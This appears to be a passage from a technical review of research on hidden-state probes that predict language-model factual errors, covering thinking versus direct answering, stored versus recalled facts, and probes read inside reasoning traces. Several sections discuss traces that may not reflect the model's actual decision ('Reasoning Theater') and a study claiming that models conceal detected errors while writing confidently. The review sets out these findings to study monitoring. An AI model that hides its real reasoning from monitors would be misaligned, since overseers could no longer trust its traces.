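Models that can answer with or without thinking give the clearest measure of how many labels change. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off. An empty thinking block after the question turned thinking off, so the model went straight to its answer. Both modes used the same weights. Another language model compared each answer with the answer key, and a reply such as "I don't know" counted as wrong.

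The first four columns of figures show how the results changed from direct answering to thinking, as percentages of all questions. The last two show how well a perfect predictor of direct-answer correctness would predict correctness after thinking.

| Model | Stayed wrong | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.98 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 19.32 | 82.3% | 0.77 |
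| Qwen3-4B | 48.06 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 33.96 | 82.0% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.08 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 44.68 | 80.8% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.43 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 52.36 | 82.8% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.60 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 54.92 | 83.5% | 0.83 |

For the smallest model, the perfect predictor agrees with the new results on the questions that stayed wrong or stayed right, which make up 62.98 + 19.32 = 82.3 percent. A predictor that only says yes or no produces many ties, and its AUROC is the average of two shares: the right answers it scores high and the wrong answers it scores low. After thinking, 31.64 percent of answers are right and 68.36 percent are wrong, so

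AUROC = ½ (19.32/31.64 + 62.98/68.36) = ½ (0.611 + 0.921) = 0.77.

Used as a warning system, this predictor would flag 75 percent of the questions, and the thinking model would get 16 percent of those right. The model would get 22 percent of the unflagged questions wrong. If the probe reproduces its training labels exactly, refining its direction or cutoff cannot remove these errors.

A probe that reads the last token of the question gives the same score whether thinking is on or off, because the empty thinking block that Qwen3 uses to turn thinking off comes after that token. The model's answer may still differ between the two modes.

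Some of the changes are probably sampling noise, because Wang and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness. A model that is right half the time would often change its result between two direct runs. But their training data for Qwen3-4B shows that many differences are systematic. They sampled six answers per question in each mode and kept only questions with an extreme gap, such as six right with thinking and none without. Of 76,523 questions, 5,660 (7.4 percent) qualified. If both modes had the same chance of success on every question, fewer than 0.4 percent would qualify.

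Overall accuracy can stay the same even when thinking changes which answers are correct. On PopQA, which includes questions about people's occupations and birthplaces, Qwen3-1.7B got 14.9 percent right both with and without thinking, but thinking corrected 4.09 percent of the answers and spoiled 4.10 percent. A perfect predictor of which direct answers are correct would reach an AUROC of about 0.84 on the thinking model's results, and between 0.83 and 0.86 for the larger models. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, thinking corrected 16.76 percent of the smallest model's answers and spoiled only 1.84 percent. Like the Datalog problems, these contain everything the model needs to check its steps.

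One model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it replied without thinking. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that when thinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the reasoning trace often contains phrases like "But wait". The model could recall the right answer in these cases, so a probe that detects missing knowledge would probably not flag the errors.

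A real probe could do better than the AUROCs in the table, because it gives graded scores. Suppose it gave low scores to the questions Qwen3-1.7B gets wrong with and without thinking, middling scores to those that thinking corrects, and high scores to those the model gets right directly. Its AUROC on the thinking model's results would be 0.95, even if it were trained only on direct answers. Whether real scores follow this order is an open question, and depends on whether the model's hidden state for a question shows that it has stored a fact it can't immediately retrieve.

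Further training can change the labels again. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on factual questions by reinforcement learning, with six thinking answers and two direct ones in each group. Each answer's reward was compared with an expected average of

0.75 μ_T + 0.25 μ_N,

where μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards with and without thinking. Suppose that thinking answers are right 40 percent of the time and direct ones 80 percent, with rewards of 1 and −1. The averages are −0.2 and 0.6, so the mixed average is 0. A wrong thinking answer is then 1 point below average, compared with 0.8 in a group of thinking answers only, and training discourages it more strongly. The mixed groups raised TriviaQA accuracy with thinking from 46.1 to 49.1 percent and reduced the number of right answers that thinking spoiled. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 47.4 percent and barely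 changed that number.

### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking can help a model answer questions that involve no steps to work through, such as when somebody was born, though it isn't obvious why. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this rate for every model on both of their question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on a checked version of SimpleQA, so it did more than make already likely answers more frequent. Questions labelled as needing several steps benefited no more than simple ones.

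Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the trace's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into thinking mode. On SimpleQA, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, then made results worse.

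In one of their examples, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. The trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. Filler of the same length as the trace also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

The content of the trace helps too, because recalling related facts can help the model recall the answer. Without thinking, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. When it listed the kings in order in its trace, it reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking turned off. The model found more right answers with this list than with meaningless text of similar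 length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a short list of facts worked as well as full thinking.

But the model may invent these intermediate facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with web searches and compared traces with no false facts to traces with at least one. On SimpleQA, 41.4 percent of the traces with no false facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 percent of the others. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the gap. A smaller gap remained when they compared traces for the same question, but this is still a correlation. A false fact may mislead the model, or it may just be a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

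Both effects occur after the question ends, so a probe at the end of the question can't observe them. At best, it can detect that thinking is likely to succeed, for instance because the model has stored the fact somewhere.

### Stored facts and reachable facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to every question. In two of the tasks, the model reads the original article up to the point where the fact appears and must supply the fact without thinking. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on at least one of these tasks. It counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions. Two of these follow the direction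 of the article, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all facts without thinking, and 11 to 12 percent with thinking. In models designed to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but only about 5 to 20 percent of those that were not stored. Some of the successes in the second group may be inferences or educated guesses, and others may be stored facts that the storage test missed.

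Thinking helped most with rare facts, which questions about obscure people tend to depend on. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 percent from the most-viewed fifth. Of these stored facts, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones without thinking. Thinking added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. If the same holds for the model it monitors, a probe trained on direct answers would give outdated warnings most often on unfamiliar subjects.

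These figures are hard to compare with accuracy on single questions because a fact doesn't count as "known" if the model fails even one reverse question. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. A model is much more likely to have stored nothing about a person without an article. Smaller models also store fewer facts. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lacked 85 percent of those tested, and the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23 percent. Researchers usually build probes on models in or near this size range, where thinking can recover fewer hidden facts.

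### Three possible targets for a probe

A knowledge-boundary probe might predict whether the model has stored a fact, whether it can give the fact directly, or whether it can give it after thinking. These results show that the three can differ for the same question.

| What happens to the fact | Stored | Right directly | Right after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls it at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
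| The model needs to think | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model never reaches it | Yes | No | No |
| The model reasons itself out of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model never learned it | No | No | Rarely |

The usual labels record whether the model answers correctly without thinking. A probe that matches them perfectly still raises a false alarm when the model needs to think to get the answer right, and it misses the error when thinking leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one. A probe for stored facts avoids that false alarm, but it raises no alarm when the model has stored a fact and fails to recall it, which is where a strong model may invent an answer. Predicting a reasoning model's errors requires labels made with thinking on, and predicting its hallucinations also requires labels that separate wrong answers from declined ones.

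A probe may detect more than its labels measure. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), *Inside-Out*, an earlier study by Gekhman's group, found that a model's hidden states can rank the right answer highest even when the model consistently fails to write it. A probe trained on direct answers might therefore also detect whether the model has stored a fact, and give middling scores to facts the model can recall only by thinking. Researchers could test this by labelling the same questions in all three ways and comparing the frozen probe's AUROC on each set of labels. If its AUROC were highest on the storage labels, the probe would suit a thinking model better than its training labels suggest.

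### Predicting success before thinking starts

The obvious way to fix out-of-date labels is to let the reasoning model think, grade its final answers and fit a new probe at the end of the prompt. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stop Before You Fail* for four reasoning models on about 120 competition mathematics problems. Linear probes on the last prompt token predicted with 97 to 99 percent accuracy whether the model would eventually solve a problem.

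That figure probably overstates how well a model's hidden states predict whether it will succeed. The problems came from four competitions of different difficulty, and each test set had at most 24 of them. A classifier that knew only which competition a problem came from was 63 to 67 percent accurate, and one that used the length and format of the text was 56 to 72 percent accurate. The hidden states clearly contained more information than these features, but it may still have been about how hard a problem is for anyone, not for that model in particular. On GSM8K, a single collection of easier problems, the probes' accuracy fell to between 70 and 89 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it was 81 to 94 percent.

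Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, and applied them to GSM8K and the AIME competition. The probes caught 90 to 100 percent of the failures. But this test doesn't account for false alarms, so a probe that flagged every question would catch 100 percent.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ran GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings to vary how long it thinks. At each setting, they labelled mathematics problems by whether the most common of five answers was right, and fitted a new probe.

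| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Non-linear probe, AUROC | Text only, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe got worse as the model thought longer, even though its labels were always up to date. New labels remove one source of error but can't guarantee a good probe, because with longer thinking, more of what decides the result happens after the prompt. At the high setting, a small neural network did much better than the linear probe, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a form less accessible to a linear probe. The neural network didn't help on the related task of predicting the share of attempts that would succeed. On that task, the linear probe's rank correlation with the true share fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and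 the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

A probe for how hard human students found the problems did about equally well at both settings, with correlations of 0.84 at the low setting and 0.83 at the high one. A probe can therefore detect from a reasoning model's hidden states that a question looks hard, but be less able to predict whether the model will solve it. The same could happen with questions about people, if a probe detects that a name is rare but not whether thinking will help the model recall the fact.

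The decline was small on programming problems, from 0.71 at the low setting to 0.69 at the high one. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe's AUROC on these problems was 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of a classifier that used only the words. None of these tests covers simple factual questions. Earlier question-only probes worked better on trivia than on mathematics, so the loss from longer thinking might be smaller on factual questions, or it might depend on how often thinking changes the answers.

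### Unanswerable questions are not all alike

Some researchers instead train probes to recognise unanswerable questions, such as a problem with a necessary number missing. Training a model to reason doesn't make these questions answerable, so their labels stay correct. If the probes also worked on answerable questions that require facts the model lacks, researchers could avoid relabelling.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested how well these probes transfer across six datasets, using six instruct models. Two datasets contained mathematics problems with missing information, two contained questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and two contained questions nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Within each dataset, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. When applied unchanged to the other dataset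 of the same kind, they reached 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages.

When probes were trained on one kind of question and tested on another, the results depended on the model and layer. Probes trained on unsettled questions from the SelfAware dataset scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets, which is close to guessing. The wording of the SelfAware questions may partly explain this, since a classifier that used only word frequencies separated the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that could be predicted from the words, the score on mathematics rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They therefore leave open whether models represent unsettled questions separately.

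The old probes also failed when a user supplied the details of a task over several messages. At the middle and late layers, where they worked best on single questions, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. They often classified a conversation as complete one or two messages too early. Like those later messages, a thinking trace changes the context available to the model after the original question, though it is a different kind of text.

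A question about an obscure person's birthplace fits none of these categories. It is fully specified and has a definite answer, but the model may not have learned that answer. So even transfer between similar datasets is weak evidence that an unanswerability probe would detect invented biographies.

### Features for familiar names

A more direct signal is whether the model recognises the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction, or feature, is active on only some inputs, and many correspond to a property people can name.

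The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers discarded the rest. At the last token of each name, they gave every feature a score:

s = share of known subjects on which it is active − share of unknown subjects on which it is active.

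Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown subjects. The feature chosen as the most general was the one with the highest minimum score across the four types of subject. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and another on "Wilson Brown", an invented player.

These features also affected the models' behavior. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model but applied the features to the chat model. Adding the unknown-subject direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question, even about well-known players. Adding the known-subject direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, so these results show what the directions can do rather than what they normally do. The reverse experiment gives better evidence of the unknown-subject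 direction's normal role. When the team removed that direction from the model's weights, the model declined far less often.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tended to decline questions by default, and features for familiar names suppressed this tendency. The researchers traced some hallucinations to names that were familiar enough to suppress it even though the model lacked the requested fact. Recognising a name is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can answer a particular question about the person.

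The direction kept its role through instruction tuning from base to chat model, which is encouraging for frozen probes. But no published study appears to have tested features for known and unknown names on a reasoning model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) comes closest in method, using sparse autoencoders to compare R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with thinking on and off. It found fewer but more strongly active features with thinking on, but it concerns how the model reasons through problems rather than which names it recognises.

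The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced their findings on Llama 3.1 8B, the direct parent of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A researcher could apply the same features to the distilled model, at the last token of each name, and compare them with its answers before and after thinking. If the features still separated familiar from unfamiliar names but predicted only the answers before thinking, the signal would have survived distillation but lost its link to the final answer. Running the same test on a model before and after RLVR would show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

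## Reading a probe inside the thinking trace

A thinking trace often contains claims that the model later abandons. Suppose we ask a reasoning model where Elena Marsh, an invented painter, was born. The model writes three sentences and then gives the right answer, Leeds.

| Sentence in the trace | Is the claim true? | Does the model believe it? | Is the step sound? | Will the final answer be right? |
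|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in York." | No | Can't tell from the text | No | Yes |
| "But wait, York is only where she studied." | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| "Her parents lived in Leeds, so she was born there." | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |

Each column is a different target for a probe and needs its own labels. To get these labels, a researcher can check a claim against a reference, interrupt the model to see what it would answer at that point, judge whether a sentence has any support, or grade the final answer. The Leeds sentence is true, but its inference is unsound because parents can live in a city where their child was not born.

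A truthfulness probe should score the York sentence low and the other two high. Its warning would be correct about the sentence but a false alarm for a user who sees only the answer "Leeds". A probe for the final answer should raise no warning. Belief is harder to measure, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

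The text around a claim also makes a probe's scores harder to interpret. Truthfulness probes are usually trained on complete, isolated statements, but the hidden state at the end of the Leeds sentence can also reflect the York claim and the doubt about it. Traces also contain questions and suppositions, such as "was it York?", which are neither true nor false.

### What happens to false claims

In traces that end in a wrong answer, the model drops or corrects about half of its false claims. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed individual claims through traces about RFCs, the public documents that define internet protocols. They chose this subject because they could check every claim against the documents. They kept only questions on which the model's repeated answers agreed, 439 wrong and 500 right.

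The traces behind wrong answers contained 53 claims on average, of which 6.7 were false. The model adopted 46 percent of its false claims, corrected 42 percent and rejected 13 percent. A probe that detected false claims perfectly would raise six or seven warnings in an average trace of this kind, and more than half would concern claims that the model corrected or rejected. The number of warnings would still be a good predictor of whether the final answer was right, because traces behind right answers contained only 0.25 false claims on average. The difference is probably larger here than in ordinary use, because the selection left out questions on which the model wavered.

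Lu and colleagues also inserted about three false statements into each question in another set. In the traces that ended in a hallucination, the model corrected or rejected 74 percent of these statements. But it also produced about five false claims of its own and adopted 56 percent of them, sometimes to support a premise it had already recognised as wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that thinking longer about an uncertain fact adds no evidence and may lead the model to confuse one person or place with another.

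Phrases that express doubt, such as "but wait" and "hold on", appeared about 20 times per 1,000 tokens in traces that led to wrong answers, compared with 12 times in traces that led to right answers. A probe inside a trace should therefore have to outperform a simple count of such phrases.

When researchers corrected false claims in the model's traces, the model accepted 72 percent of the corrections, but only 22.5 percent of the attempts turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one. Three existing detection formulas, which use word probabilities, attention or hidden states, performed near chance, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.53. Sampling many answers and measuring how much their meanings differed reached 0.85 but took days to run. None of the three formulas uses a trained probe, so their poor results don't show that a probe would also do poorly.

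### Grading answers along the way

Mathematics makes it easy to label answers inside a trace, because a model often reaches one answer, rechecks it and works out another, and each can be compared with an answer key. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and compare it with the key. They then trained a small classifier, often a linear one, on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part. In the birthplace trace, such a probe should score York low and Leeds high. It estimates whether a claim is true only when the claim is a candidate answer.

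The study covered five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and QwQ-32B, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on three collections of math problems and on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

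The signal carried over fairly well between the two easier mathematics collections but poorly from mathematics to logic. With QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.87 on AIME but only 0.55 on GSM8K. If a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems can fail on another set with the same model, we can't assume that probes would work on questions about people.

The probabilities transferred less well across datasets than the ranking did. The calibration error of the Llama model's MATH probe rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME. About 77 percent of the intermediate answers in the MATH training data were correct, compared with 35 percent for AIME, so the probe probably overestimated the chance that an AIME answer was correct.

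Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a part, 69 percent halfway and 79 percent at the peak. These figures are hard to interpret, because always predicting "right" would be about 77 percent accurate if the test data resembled the training data. A practical test gives better evidence. When they stopped the model once the probe rated an answer at least 85 percent likely to be right, it used 24 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent.

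The team also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it did worse than the probes on the distilled model. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the Instruct model's probe was trained on one short solution per problem, while the distilled model's traces supplied about six labelled answers per problem. The researchers also didn't apply the Instruct model's probe to the distilled model, so the result shows nothing about frozen probes.

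### New errors and lasting errors

A probe can warn about a single sentence or about the trace so far, and these warnings mean different things. In the birthplace example, only the York sentence introduces an error, and the next sentence removes it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each kind of warning in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The questions they used are closer to factual recall than most in this field, since many come from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that combine several facts.

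Anthropic's Claude 4.5 labelled every sentence twice: once for whether it introduced something false or unsupported, and once for whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong. The sentence probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states within the sentence. For token j of a sentence with L tokens, the weight is proportional to

exp((j − 1)/(L − 1)),

so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The probe for the trace so far reads the same average together with the sentence probe's score. The last column of the table shows how well this second probe judged the trace as a whole from its final sentence.

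| Model | Sentences with a new error | Sentences where the reasoning had gone wrong | Sentence probe, AUROC | Whole trace, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39% | 59% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 51% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 28% | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Errors lasted well beyond the sentences that introduced them, especially in the distilled model. The score for the trace so far rose quickly after an error but fell only after several sentences of correction. On a short trace like the one about Elena Marsh, the score might still be high when the model answers "Leeds".

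With the sentence probe, the share of errors that a fixed cutoff catches can also depend on position in the trace. At a cutoff of 0.5, probes on the Llama Instruct model found only about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace but more than 80 percent in the last third, even though their AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82. A probe may therefore flag more errors late in a trace simply because its scores are higher there, while separating true from false less well.

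The labels make the task look somewhat easier than it is. A judge first decided whether the final answer was right, and that decision guided the sentence labels, so they partly reflect the outcome. The researchers also removed traces whose labels changed in ways they considered illogical, including a "severe logical epiphany", which may have excluded some abrupt recoveries.

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, retrained on the new sentence labels, reached AUROCs of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.91 on the three models. A method that looks for a general truth direction, also retrained, reached only 0.58 to 0.68. The 2023 design therefore works on traces when retrained, but nobody tested it with its original weights.

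### The answer the model is heading towards

A model may settle on an answer long before its trace shows it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, whether or not that choice was right, so it comes closest of these studies to measuring belief. The study used the full DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, both trained with reinforcement learning, rather than only distilled models.

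Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns where in the trace to look, worked much better. In its simplest form, it learns a vector q, gives the hidden state h_i of token i the weight

a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j),

and classifies the weighted average Σ a_i h_i. The researchers trained it on beginnings of traces of varying length, so it could make a prediction at any point.

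On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start of the trace. The monitor, another language model that read only the text, could predict it only much later. On GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions, the probe and the monitor improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes of their accuracy over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

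Answering a question about a birthplace also depends mainly on recall, so DeepSeek-R1 might write "She was born in York" even though it would already answer "Leeds" if interrupted. In one of the researchers' examples, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90 percent throughout.

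However, some of the doubts expressed in the text were genuine. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that level. Changes of mind and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent in these traces, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in the others. But the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether these remarks came before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

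At the start of a trace, the probe was more accurate on larger models, and on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model its accuracy was close to chance. Results from the small models that most probe researchers use may therefore underestimate how early a large model commits to an answer.

If a model is equally certain of a true and a false birthplace, this kind of probe should be equally confident about both, which limits its use for detecting hallucinations. Four fixed options also make the task much easier than an open question, where the probe would need to recognise thousands of cities. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) avoids training a probe by using the model's output layer to turn intermediate hidden states into word probabilities. But it tracks the probability of the correct answer, so a researcher has to know that answer in advance.

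### Noticed errors or hard questions

A probe can predict a wrong answer by detecting that the question is hard, without detecting any error. This is the main problem with *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that models notice their own mistakes but write as if they were confident. Its logistic-regression probe on Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 100 mathematics problems and predicted wrong answers on 200 others with an AUROC of 0.95.

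That figure comes from the last token of the trace. After the first step, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 on 89 traces, while a classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59. The researchers take the difference of 0.20 as evidence that the model conceals an error it has detected. But a hidden state in the first step can also reflect the question, which the classifier did not see, so the probe may just detect that the question is hard.

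Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard problem and gets one right. A probe scores every attempt at the hard problem 1 and every attempt at the easy one 0. Of the 100 pairs of one wrong and one right attempt, the probe ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one incorrectly, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every attempt the same score.

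The decisive control would be to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem after the first step. A probe that still separates them must be using something other than difficulty. A simpler check is to train a probe on the last token of the question with the same labels. If it also reached 0.79, the first reasoning step would have added nothing. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) includes such a question-only probe in a study of whether traces reflect the real reasons for an answer. That probe carried some signal on its own data but failed to transfer, so difficulty alone probably didn't explain why the main probe transferred.

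Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, apparently using scores from the end of the trace. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong attempts. The table gives the gap between the average scores of right and wrong attempts in standard deviations (d). The last column converts d to an AUROC with the bell-curve formula, Φ(d/√2).

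| Model | Problems with mixed results | Gap, d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For most of the ordinary models, the probe seems to detect something about the individual attempt, but far less than 0.95 suggests. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the AUROC across problems was 0.85, but right attempts had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance with only 14 problems. This model is distilled, although Yuan and colleagues call it RL-trained, so the study contains no direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

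The researchers also used the probe to choose the best of several attempts at each problem. With 12 attempts from the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe's choices were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for random choices and 75 percent for a majority vote. They conclude that the signal can diagnose errors but not fix them. Difficulty would explain this result too, because a probe that mainly detects hard problems would be little help in choosing between attempts at the same problem.

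At the end of a trace, a probe may also be reading the announced answer. Zollicoffer and Vu (2026) propose two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. One replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The other deletes the sentences that announce an answer. A detector whose performance depends on those sentences is not evaluating the reasoning. In their experiments, a simple scorer based on hedging words, step length and vocabulary shared between responses was competitive with more complex methods.

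### Finding the step that fails

Predicting the outcome is also easier than finding the step that caused it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and thinking switched on. They restarted the model from many points in each trace and counted how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate stays at or below 10 percent for the rest of the trace.

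For example, suppose the success rates after five successive steps are 60, 5, 30, 0 and 0 percent. The fourth step is the failing one. The second causes a larger drop, but the model partly recovers at the third. A probe can therefore struggle to identify the failing step as the model writes it, because whether the model recovers from a bad step depends partly on what it writes later.

A probe trained on final answers reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using 11 text features, such as how often the model checked its work or changed course, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger, so the hidden states added only 0.03 to 0.04. On wrong answers from the larger model, the probe with its cutoff at 0.5 missed 81 percent of the traces in which one step had ruined the attempt, and 47 percent of the traces that could still have been rescued at every point tested.

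No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that used only the length of the trace and guessed a late step. On the smaller model, even a probe trained to find that step did worse than the rule in all ten runs. These results are a strong reason not to treat a sudden jump in a correctness score as the place where the reasoning went wrong. They cover only certain layers and probe designs, so hidden states may still contain information about where the failing step is.

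### Following the score from token to token

Reading a probe at every token produces a curve of scores, which may be more informative than any one score. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used this method on seven reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families to predict harmful responses and mathematical errors, but didn't test it on hallucinations. When the probe read one token at a time, its score changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

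Combining the tokens made the curves much steadier. One method averages them, and another keeps the highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal representation. The study also compared probes trained on the models' own traces with probes trained on existing messages placed in a template with a question about whether the message was harmful. The table gives the AUROC for predicting harmful responses, averaged over the seven models.

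| How the probe reads the trace | Trained on templates | Trained on the model's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Average of tokens | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Maximum so far | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A probe trained without traces can therefore work on them, at least for harmfulness and when training and testing use the same model. The change of text lowered performance by 15 points with a single token, but by only 2 to 4 points with combined tokens. The approach may work less well for truth, because a harmful request stays relevant throughout a trace, while the false claim about York appears in only one sentence. A running maximum of the probe's scores could stay high even after the model corrects that error.

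The mathematics results are less encouraging. The researchers again used templates, filled with material from ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions with labelled errors. The probes scored 0.66 to 0.76 on the MATH collection and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, where on some models they ranked right and wrong answers worse than guessing would. Badly formatted answers lowered at least one of the GSM8K scores. Correctness is closer to truthfulness than harmfulness is, so these results are more relevant to detecting hallucinations.

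Chrabąszcz and colleagues then described each curve by features such as its slope, its variability and how often it crossed its average, and trained another classifier on these features. This raised the AUROC by an average of 6 points across seven types of MATH problem, each left out of training in turn. The classifier was almost as good after the first 5 percent of the trace as at the end. They attribute this to instability that appears almost immediately, but a probe that detects hard problems would produce the same pattern.

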